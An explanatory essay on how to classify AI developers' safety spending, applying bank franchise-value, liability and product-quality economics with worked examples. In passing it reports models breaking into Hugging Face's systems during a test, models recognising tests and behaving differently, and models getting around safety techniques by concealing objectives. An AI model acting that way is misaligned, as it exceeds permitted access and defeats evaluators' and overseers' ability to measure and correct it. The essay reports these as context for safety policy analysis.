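# Is AI safety spending risk control, product quality or research?

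## What AI developers spend on safety and why its category matters

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend money on making them safer. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, and pay for staff and computing power to monitor them afterwards. Sometimes they give up revenue by holding a model back. Most of this is voluntary. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn any of these practices into law. How much safety the public gets therefore depends a good deal on what companies find worth paying for, which may depend on how many rivals they have.

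If a regulator split one large AI developer into several smaller ones, or let two developers merge, the total effort on safety could rise or fall. Either decision would change what economists call market structure, which includes how many firms compete, how large each one is, and how easily buyers can switch between them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn wrote a 2026 working paper on the race to build human-level AI. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school he heads, that the project started from the question of market structure: "Should there be one firm? Should there be many firms?"

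The AI industry is too young to have a record of break-ups and mergers from which to read off an answer. Economists have to borrow from industries with longer histories, and which industry they borrow from depends on what sort of thing they take safety spending to be. There are three obvious candidates:

- Prudential risk control: measures that lower the chance or cost of a failure that would hurt the firm itself. A bank that holds extra capital against bad loans is doing this.
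- Product quality: a feature of the product that buyers value and would pay for if they could see it, such as the reliability of a car.
- Research: work with an uncertain outcome that produces new knowledge, and that a firm usually pays for before it has sold anything.

An economist who compares AI developers to banks will ask how much future profit each of the smaller firms would have left to protect. Someone who studies product quality will ask whether customers with more sellers to choose from would pick the safer one or just the cheaper one. Someone who studies innovation will ask whether a smaller firm can still afford a laboratory, and whether it would gain enough from a discovery that its rivals can also use. They can easily reach different conclusions.

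The question comes from a comparison with banking. A firm's franchise value is the present value of the future profits it would lose if it failed or a regulator closed it. The franchise-value hypothesis holds that firms with more franchise value take more care. If this is also true of AI developers, it is a reason to hesitate before breaking one up. But the hypothesis applies to them only to the extent that their safety spending resembles a bank's caution, and it isn't obvious that it does.

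### Six kinds of safety spending

Six kinds of safety spending appear repeatedly in what AI developers publish, and they have so little in common that one category may not fit them all.

Developers spend money on staff, data and compute (the processing power of specialised chips) to train models to behave as intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that it builds methods, training environments and datasets to make Claude "helpful, harmless, and honest". No separate figure for spending on this work seems to be public, and one would be hard to produce because the training that stops a model from giving harmful answers also makes it follow instructions, which customers pay for.

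Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that stress-tests the company's models, works on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Testing takes specialists' time and compute, and often delays the release, but there is no reliable estimate of its total cost. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that testing has become harder because models now more often recognise a test and behave differently in it. This probably makes the same degree of assurance more expensive than it used to be.

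A developer also has to protect its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting them involves restricting access to the files, securing the machines that hold them and watching for intruders. Anthropic covers weight security in its *Risk Report* (2026), alongside the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that confine models during training and tests. The costs of this kind of work don't appear to be public.

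Once a model is on sale, developers watch it for misuse. Classifiers, usually smaller models that detect forbidden content, screen what users ask and what the model answers, and staff look into suspicious accounts. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, says its safeguards at this stage aim to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale". The closest available cost figure is for monitoring OpenAI's internal work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new system that monitors the company's riskiest training and tests adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. The 20% is a rough average. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, explains that OpenAI estimated it as a share of the monitored inference compute (the compute used to run a model) and expects it to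 vary widely from task to task. Monitoring customers' use could cost much more or less.

Of the kinds of safety spending, alignment and interpretability research has the best figure. Alignment researchers look for ways to make future models do what people intend, and interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on those measurements, reports that safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

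The sixth kind is delaying or restricting a release. It may need no spending, but the developer delays or loses revenue and may lose some of its lead over rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety at the same time. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test. An unreleased model called Astra also looked as if it might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

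That pause cost OpenAI the extra income that later models would have earned by arriving earlier, less anything saved by not training, and nobody outside the company can quantify that. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to investors' figures that 刘 relays, or about half a billion dollars a week, but the pause didn't stop sales of existing models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said that the effect would fall on later releases.

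### How far the figures go

The 6% is a share of compute, not of Anthropic's total spending on safety. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is a good reason to use it, but safety research seldom needs the huge computing runs that train a leading model, and Anthropic warned that the share does not represent its overall effort. The estimate is also low because the company left out work that improves safety and capability together, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It covers one week at one company.

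Sources disagree about what a second number from the same measurement, 12%, refers to. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-led research and development, where AI systems do most of the work. So does 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led work. The first reading is more likely right because the accounts supporting it are fuller.

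The 6% also can't be converted into dollars, because it is a share of research compute only, and neither of the two reported figures for Anthropic's compute is a research budget. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported the $567 billion figure from the company's share prospectus, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

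Other measures also have problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated from staffing that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and likened the investment in them to "a rounding error" next to the money spent on more powerful systems. Six per cent of research compute is small but more than a rounding error, so the choice of measure matters a lot. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, uses the companies' publications and opens with a warning that the link between this measure and what it is meant to capture is dubious.

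All of these attempts are difficult because safety work and capability work overlap. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would let a regulator limit the compute used for capabilities. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to say which activities will improve a model's capabilities, and settled for a rule that errs towards counting doubtful cases as capability work. Anthropic similarly left dual-purpose work out of the safety total, and both choices make safety's share look smaller.

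### Four questions that separate the categories

Better accounting would help show how much developers spend on safety, but not whether that spending is risk control, product quality or research. Four questions are more useful for deciding that.

1. Who bears the loss if the safety measure is missing? It may be the firm, its customers, or people who are neither. Harm to that last group is outside harm, which economists call an externality. The Hugging Face break-in had some of each: the intrusion hit another company's systems, and OpenAI then lost two weeks of training. Prudential risk control covers only the part of the loss that comes back to the firm. How much comes back depends partly on the law, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the consumers who buy them should be accountable.

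2. Can buyers see the safety, and will they pay for it? Both halves have to hold before a developer can sell safety as quality. Some outside help with the seeing exists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, grades developers, and gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Much stays hidden all the same. When OpenAI announced its pause, 刘 writes, some commenters online asked what evidence would let users verify the company's safety work, and others suspected that "safety" might be a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. From outside, the two are hard to tell apart. Willingness to pay is a separate matter, since a customer may understand perfectly well that a model is safer for the world at large and still prefer a cheaper one.

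3. Does the cost grow with sales? A per-unit cost does, while a firm pays a fixed cost once, however much it sells. Take some invented numbers. A developer handles 10 billion conversations a year, spends one cent on monitoring each, and spends $50 million on testing its model before release. Its bill is $100 million for monitoring plus $50 million for testing. Now split it into five equal firms, each with its own model. Monitoring still costs $100 million in total, because the number of conversations has not changed. Testing to the same standard costs $250 million, and each firm has a fifth of the old sales from which to recover its $50 million. The five could test less, or share the work, or pay up. Real costs are less tidy than this. OpenAI's 20% overhead rises with the amount of training and testing that the company monitors, which is neither a fixed sum nor tied directly to sales. Anthropic's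 oversight of its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) also follows the volume of activity: its automated checks blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analysed for August 2026, IT之家 reports, while only about 50 conversation records a week went up to human reviewers.

4. Can rivals copy the result? The benefit that rivals get from one firm's research without paying for it is a spillover. A guard on a data centre produces none to speak of. A published method for training honest models can produce a great deal, and some developers spread their results on purpose: Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its measurement methods in detail so that other laboratories could use them, and OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned from its pause. For the firm that pays, a spillover means that part of the return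 goes to its competitors. For the public it can mean that one discovery makes every developer's models safer, including those of companies that spent nothing on the work.

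## Safety spending as prudential risk control

Safety spending counts as prudential risk control only if the failure it guards against would hurt the firm itself. A developer is controlling its own risk if it screens its model for help with biological weapons because an attack would bring lawsuits and a shutdown order. If another developer ran the same screening out of concern for strangers, its spending would belong in a different category.

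*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists their usual names for three ways to manage a possible loss. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, self-insurance makes it smaller, and market insurance means paying someone else to bear it. In a warehouse, sound wiring is self-protection against fire, sprinklers are self-insurance, and an insurance policy covers the remaining damage. Most of what AI developers call safety work is self-protection. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights both aim to prevent losses. Monitoring is also partly self-insurance, because staff who catch misuse early limit the damage.

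This matters for the comparison with banks, because the most famous safeguard in banking is a cushion.

### Bank capital and bank risk management

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, not money kept in a vault. If a bank funds $100 million of loans with $92 million from depositors and $8 million from its owners, the $8 million is its capital. If the bank then loses $5 million on its loans, the owners' share shrinks to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If it loses $10 million, the owners lose their whole $8 million and the other $2 million falls on the depositors, or on whoever insures them.

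Capital therefore absorbs losses. It also gives the owners a stake, which should make them more careful about lending. Owners with almost nothing at stake may prefer a gamble, because they keep the winnings while others cover most of the losses. The bank has not spent the $8 million, but lent it out to earn interest, though owners' money may cost the bank more than deposits would.

If an AI developer spends $8 million on testing, the tests may make an accident less likely, but that money won't be available after an accident to compensate victims or keep the company going. A developer's closest equivalent to bank capital is its unspent money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims because they could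 not buy as much insurance as they wanted.

Safety spending looks more like what a bank spends on risk management, which pays for staff who monitor the bank's risks and can object to them, and for the systems they use. A bank could hire risk managers to please its regulators and then ignore them, so Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether risk management helps at US bank holding companies, which own banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk-management function was. A 2010 draft used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed companies. Those that scored high in 2006, just before the financial crisis, had less exposure to private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are backed by bundles of home loans and have no government-backed guarantee. During the crisis, the high scorers had fewer bad loans, less tail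 risk (exposure to rare and very large losses) and better returns for shareholders.

Cautious banks might both hire strong risk managers and lend carefully, in which case the managers would explain little of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each company with itself in other years from 2000 to 2008, controlling for size, profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. Higher scores still went with lower risk. The published version extends the period to 1995–2010, relates risk to the company's earlier score, and finds that higher scores went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets. These comparisons rule out lasting differences between banks as the explanation. They can't entirely rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and brought in a new risk chief and a stricter lending policy at the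 same time.

There is decent evidence that risk management lowers banks' risk. But the index measures how a bank organises its risk management, not how much it spends on it, and the study does not test whether banks with fewer competitors do more of it. The comparison has to rely on the franchise-value hypothesis for that link.

### The franchise-value argument

The reasoning fits into a small calculation. A firm spends s on safety, in millions of dollars. If it spends nothing, it has a 10% chance of failing, and every further $10 million cuts whatever chance remains by a little under two-thirds. The probability of failure is then 0.1·exp(−s/10). If the firm fails, it loses its franchise value V, also in millions. Its expected cost, counting both the spending and the risk, is

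s + V × 0.1·exp(−s/10).

One more million lowers the probability of failure by about 0.01·exp(−s/10), and the firm values that reduction at V times as much. It goes on spending until the last million buys exactly a million's worth of protection, which happens at

s = 10·ln(V/100).

A firm with a franchise value of V = 1,000 spends $23 million and fails 1% of the time. With V = 400 it spends $14 million and fails 2.5% of the time. Below V = 100 it spends nothing. Above that level, the firm's best choice gives a failure probability of 10/V, so halving the franchise value within that range doubles the risk.

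Total safety spending can be a misleading way to judge a policy, because it can rise while the risk of failure also rises. To continue with invented numbers, suppose a regulator splits the first firm in two, and competition between the halves leaves each with V = 400. Together they spend $28 million, more than the single firm did, but the chance that at least one of them fails is about 4.9%, up from 1%, if their failures are independent.

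Keeley (1990) proposed the hypothesis in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, arguing that American banks took more risks once growing competition had reduced the value of their charters. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) developed a formal model in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, in which banks competing for deposits bid away the profits that had kept them careful. Later theoretical and empirical work is mixed on whether competition makes banks riskier or safer.

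Keeley judged a bank's caution by how much capital it held and by the interest it had to pay on large uninsured deposits, neither of which measures spending on safety. Even if Keeley was right about banks, the calculation above applies to AI developers only if a safety failure would cost a developer its franchise value, competition lowers that value, and the spending makes that failure less likely.

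### Would a safety failure finish an AI developer?

None has come close so far. Even the break-in at Hugging Face cost OpenAI little more than its two-week pause.

Large legal bills have done little damage either. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the company's settlement with authors in July 2026. Insurance did not pay for all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Copyright isn't what most people mean by safety, but the case gives some idea of how a large liability affects a company like Anthropic. The settlement had been public for months when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026), and it amounted to less than 0.2% of that valuation.

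A catastrophe could turn the public and regulators against AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the AI industry with nuclear power. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and argues for making developers buy insurance.) The public and regulators turned against nuclear power in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in Japan after Fukushima in 2011. Nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years. An AI developer in a similar position would lose most of its franchise value even if it never went bankrupt.

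The government might also rescue the developer. Governments increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security, and a developer that expects a rescue has less to fear from an accident. Trout observes that people who expect a harsh backlash should expect a bailout somewhat less, since each makes the other less likely. Nobody knows which would come first, and the answer may depend on the firm's size. Governments find it easier to let a small developer fail, so breaking up large developers could make the threat of failure more believable, though each firm would have less to lose.

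Under the franchise-value argument, a developer has strong reasons to prevent the few accidents that could put it out of business, but much weaker reasons to prevent the rest.

### Harm larger than the firm can pay for

The largest accidents create a different problem, because a firm's assets may be too small to pay for the harm it causes. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the possible liability as $30,000, because a court can't take any more. For the same reason, a utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

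In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, where an injurer is liable for any harm it causes, those with very few assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets. A negligence rule reduces this problem because an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, so some firms that couldn't pay in full still find it worthwhile to take care.

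Under the earlier formula, a firm that would have to pay for all the harm from a $10 billion accident would spend $46 million on safety and cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%. If the firm could lose at most $400 million from the same accident, it would spend $14 million and leave the chance at 2.5%.

But the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage a firm to spend on care. Beard (1990) pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that money a firm spends on care might otherwise have gone to its victims, which makes care cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy. This discount depends on how likely the firm is to end up paying victims, so, as Trout explains, it does little to encourage protection against rare catastrophes.

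Trout took $20 billion as roughly the limit of what commercial insurers could cover, and asked which AI developers could pay that much. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, though Trout thought Anthropic might manage it by raising more money, and could not tell about OpenAI. Those figures are from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and are badly out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than six times the amount Trout considered. If a regulator divided that money equally among five successor firms, each would have $26 billion and could still pay. For harm on that scale, breaking up a leading developer wouldn't by itself make its successors judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe.

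The $20 billion figure describes insurance, and the harm could be far greater. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. The company added that insurers may also lack the expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Trout puts the surplus behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's money would pay for roughly an eighth of a $1.1 trillion loss, and a fifth of that money would pay for roughly a fortieth.

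Even where insurers have the capacity, judgment-proof firms tend to buy too little cover. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make firms buy insurance or hold minimum assets, much as banks must hold capital. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it if they can't. That condition is a serious one for AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed the checks they needed to discipline their customers.

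Financial guarantees have worked in at least one dangerous industry. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state began to require bonds, which it can draw on if a producer leaves a mess behind. Environmental outcomes improved. Some producers left the business, mostly small ones with poor records, while the largest carried on much as before. Trout cites the study as evidence that judgment-proofness changes behaviour and that a mandate can correct it. The rule made drilling safer partly by reducing the number of producers, so a regulator might have to choose between having many small AI developers and ensuring that each can pay for its accidents.

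### Does competition lower what a developer has to lose?

In an ordinary market, more rivals should mean lower prices, thinner margins and less future profit to protect. AI developers seem a promising case for the hypothesis because so much of their value lies in the future. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue on Trout's figures, and equipment could have accounted for very little of that value.

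The effect of competition is hard to see in the valuations, though. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $60 billion to $965 billion in little more than a year, while OpenAI, Google and others were competing with it for customers. The market was growing so fast that the growth hid any effect of rivalry. Measuring that effect would require knowing Anthropic's value in the same market with fewer rivals, which nobody can observe. A company's market value is also only a rough stand-in for V, since it includes cash and other assets that would survive a failure in some form and go to creditors or owners.

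The simple calculation also leaves out how close the race is, which may matter as much as how many firms are in it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, franchise value is more like a prize that a developer may or may not win than a stream of profits that competition gradually reduces. The leader has a great deal to protect, but a developer that expects to lose unless it hurries has very little, much like a bank whose owners have almost no capital left.

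### Does the spending protect the firm that pays for it?

Safety spending is only partly prudential risk control, because a developer can lose its business through someone else's accident. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business.

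This reduces the benefit a firm gets from its own safety spending. If the firm with V = 1,000 faces a 20% chance that a rival's accident will destroy its franchise value whatever it does, its own spending protects only 80% of V, and that spending falls only from $23 million to $21 million. If the chance is 60%, it spends $14 million, the same as a firm with V = 400 and no such risk. Each additional careless rival raises the chance, so more competitors can weaken a firm's incentive to be careful even if they take none of its profits.

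After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators in the United States responded to this problem by policing each other. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades operators, and the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members. Trout sees an early version of this in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but thinks it has a very long way to go. Such an arrangement would presumably be easier for a developer with few rivals, because twenty companies are harder to monitor than four. Competition law may also be an obstacle.

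A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how much an extra million in safety spending would reduce risk. Banks have long records of which borrowers defaulted, which they can use to estimate how much a stricter lending rule would save. AI developers have no record of catastrophic accidents to learn from. Their other ways of measuring risk may also be getting less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. A developer with every reason to protect itself could therefore still spend its money on the wrong things.

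### Failing through accidents or through poor sales

The calculation so far assumes that a firm can fail in only one way. Firms also fail because they run out of money, and spending on safety can make that more likely. Evans and Gilpatric (2017) model both kinds of failure in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, which Trout discusses in detail. When a firm becomes insolvent, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, which gives them what Evans and Gilpatric call a survival motive. Whether that motive leads to more care or less depends on which kind of insolvency is the greater danger.

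If an accident is more likely than poor sales to bankrupt the firm, the firm spends heavily to avoid accidents. It may even take more care than a financially secure firm would under strict liability, which offsets the judgment-proof problem. If poor sales are the likelier cause of bankruptcy, the firm may need the money it would spend on safety to get through a bad year. It then takes less care than is efficient, and less than judgment-proofness alone would predict.

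A small change to the earlier example shows how this affects the franchise-value argument. If each $1 million of safety spending also raises the chance of failing through poor sales by 0.1 of a percentage point, the firm with V = 1,000 cuts its spending from $23 million to $16 million, and its chance of a fatal accident doubles to 2%. The firm with V = 400 cuts its spending from $14 million to between $10 million and $11 million, and its chance rises to 3.5%. The more valuable firm is still safer, but the gap between them has narrowed. However large V becomes, spending never exceeds $23 million, because a larger V gives the firm more reason to avoid failing through poor sales as well as through a fatal accident.

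Trout thought in 2025 that AI start-ups worried much more about falling behind than about being sued for a catastrophe. Anthropic is no longer short of money. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as showing positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. However, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, about three times what it had on hand. It must make those payments whether or not customers keep buying. If a break-up left the successor firms with thinner margins and the same leases, it could move them from the half of Evans and Gilpatric's model where firms are careful to the half where they are careless.

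Caution can reduce a developer's sales as well as raise its expenses. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's warning that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers. Caution has already hurt its relations with one customer, the federal government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose.

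Evidence from polluters broadly supports the idea that firms short of money take less care. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low in the same year or in earlier years. Spills were not linked to future cash flow, which makes it less likely that bad management explains both the spills and the low cash flow. Two natural experiments, in which outside events changed how much money some firms had, gave similar results. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 US firms that went bankrupt. Their rate of exceeding permit limits on pollution released into waterways rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its old level once they had filed.

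Neither study shows which mechanism is at work. A firm near bankruptcy has little cash to spend on pipes and little left to lose if they leak, so plain judgment-proofness would produce much the same pattern as Evans and Gilpatric's model. Both studies also measure financial trouble at individual firms, not competition. They support the claim that thin profits lead to less care, but they don't show how much additional rivals would reduce an AI developer's profits.

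Airlines are a closer match in one respect, since their accidents are rare and very public. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Risk control would explain this, because a profitable airline has both the money for maintenance and a business worth protecting. But the result fits equally well with treating safety as product quality, as Rose's title does. Passengers are the airline's customers, and a good margin on each ticket is also a reason not to lose their trust. Evans and Gilpatric's model leaves out this motive. They had pollution in mind, so they assumed that spending on care never brings in a sale, and Trout doubts that this holds when the people at risk are the ones buying the product.

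## Safety spending as product quality

When the people at risk from a product are the ones who buy it, a firm can earn money by making the product safer. If drivers will pay for better brakes, a carmaker has a reason to fit them even without the threat of bankruptcy or a shutdown order. An AI developer is in the same position if hospitals and banks will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

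Economists distinguish between search, experience and credence qualities. Buyers can check search qualities before they pay, such as how much luggage fits in a car. They discover experience qualities through use, such as how much fuel the car burns. They may never discover credence qualities, such as whether the airbag is badly made, because most drivers never have a crash that would reveal the defect. A product's safety can be any of the three, and the effect of competition depends heavily on which one it is.

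### If buyers can see how safe a product is

The standard result for visible safety is that the number of firms makes no difference to it. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, derive it from a simple model. A firm chooses a level of safety x, which costs it c(x) for every unit it makes and leaves the buyer with an expected harm of h(x) for every unit used. More safety raises c and lowers h. Buyers know h(x) and subtract it from what they would otherwise pay, so a firm with no legal liability still loses money on a dangerous product. If a buyer would pay u′(q) for one more unit of a harmless product, the firm can charge u′(q) − h(x), and its profit on q units is

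[u′(q) − h(x) − c(x)] × q.

Safety enters this formula only through the sum c(x) + h(x). Whatever quantity the firm sells, it earns the most by minimizing that sum. A monopolist does so to keep the saving as profit, and a competitive firm does so because a rival would otherwise offer its customers a better deal. Making the firm liable doesn't change its choice of safety level, because it then pays h(x) in damages instead of charging h(x) less.

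Suppose a firm can choose between three levels of safety:

| Safety | Cost per unit | Expected harm per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The middle level of safety has the lowest total of cost and harm. The high level costs 5 more per unit than the middle level but prevents only 2 more in harm, so buyers would rather keep the money.

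Suppose a harmless version of the product would be worth 20 − q to the buyer of the q-th unit. A monopolist sells 6 units at a price of 9. Three equal rivals, each choosing how much to produce, sell a total of 9 units at a price of 6. Under perfect competition, firms sell 12 units at a price of 3. The firms in all three cases choose middle safety, so breaking up the monopolist would lower the price without making any unit more dangerous.

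Total expected harm would still rise, from 30 under monopoly to 60 under perfect competition, because people would use twice as much. In this model a regulator has no reason to object, because the users bear the harm themselves, know about it, and still find the extra units worth buying. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that, if the model is right, competition authorities needn't worry about product safety, and courts handling unsafe products needn't consider how competitive the market is.

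The model rests on a long list of assumptions, which Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, set out so that they could drop them one at a time:

- Buyers can see how much care the firm takes before they buy, and a court can verify it afterwards.
- Before the sale, the firm and its buyers know equally much about how likely and how large the harm is.
- The firm learns nothing privately between the sale and the accident.
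- The cost of care is proportional to the amount produced.

They also assume that neither buyers nor sellers mind risk, that harm is proportional to use, and that the product hurts only its buyers. They leave out firms that can't pay the full damages they owe. If safety is a fixed cost, as much of AI developers' testing and research is, the number of firms matters.

The assumption about use also matters. Daughety and Reinganum point out that for drugs, some foods and online privacy, each further unit may add more harm than the one before. A person who has given a company a few facts has less to lose from a leak than someone who has given it everything. Suppose customers use three times as much of the product in the example, and the expected harm per unit also triples, to 30, 15 and 9. The totals become 31, 18 and 17, so high safety is now best. In such cases, anything that changes how much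 people use, including competition, also changes how safe firms should make each unit. The direction of competition's effect isn't obvious, because rivals may increase total use while each sells less, and harm from different firms' products may or may not add up.

### When some customers care more than others

In the example, every buyer faces the same expected harm and so values safety equally. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) considers a monopolist whose customers value quality differently. If the firm charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price only as far as its most reluctant customers will accept. It therefore decides whether to improve the product based on what the improvement is worth to those customers, although the public benefit depends on what the improvement is worth to the average customer.

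Suppose a firm wants to keep all ten of its customers and could add a safety feature that costs 1 per customer. Five customers would pay 3 for the feature. The other five barely find the product worth buying and would pay only 0.50 more for the feature. The firm can't raise its price by more than 0.50 without losing them, so it leaves the feature out, even though the feature is worth 17.50 to the ten customers together and would cost 10. With different tastes, the firm can make the opposite mistake. If the five reluctant customers would pay 1.20 and the others 0.50, the firm adds the feature and gains 0.20 per customer, even though the feature is worth only 8.50 in total and costs 10.

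A monopolist can therefore supply too little safety or too much, even if everyone can see how safe the product is. Spence noted that a regulator correcting this would need to know how much the average customer values quality, which prices don't reveal. For AI, a plausible guess is that casual users are the reluctant customers and care less about reliability than a hospital does. If so, a single developer charging a single price would supply too little safety.

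Developers actually sell several versions at different prices, which solves part of the problem but creates another. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) found that a monopolist selling a range of versions almost always offers lower quality than a competitive market would. The monopolist makes the cheaper versions worse so that the customers willing to pay most don't switch to them. Competition limits this because a rival can offer buyers of the cheap version something better. On this argument, having more developers would improve quality for customers at the lower end of the market, and would improve safety too if those customers can see it and want it.

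### Safety that buyers cannot see

When buyers can't observe care, however, the price depends on how safe they expect the product to be, and the firm can't raise it by being more careful. Daughety and Reinganum show that a firm that sells only once and faces no liability takes as little care as possible. Buyers foresee this, so in the example they expect a harm of 10 and pay accordingly. Cost and harm total 11 per unit instead of 8, and the firm and its customers lose the 3 they could have shared. A monopolist has the same problem as a competitive firm, so merging firms wouldn't help.

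A firm that pays for all the harm its product causes has reason to minimise the combined cost of safety and harm, c(x) + h(x), whether or not buyers can tell how safe the product is, though lawsuits add costs of their own. Proof of safety would also give firms a reason to invest in it. If proof were free, the firm with the safest product would provide it, then the next safest, until buyers took silence as a bad sign. When proof is expensive, only firms with safer products provide it.

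A product's price can sometimes show buyers that it is safe. A safe product usually costs more to make, so its maker earns less on each unit and loses less by selling fewer. It can therefore set a price so high that the maker of a dangerous product wouldn't want to match it. Buyers can then tell which product is safe, but fewer of them buy it. If firms are liable for the harm their products cause, the safe product may have the lower total cost, and its maker then signals safety with a low price.

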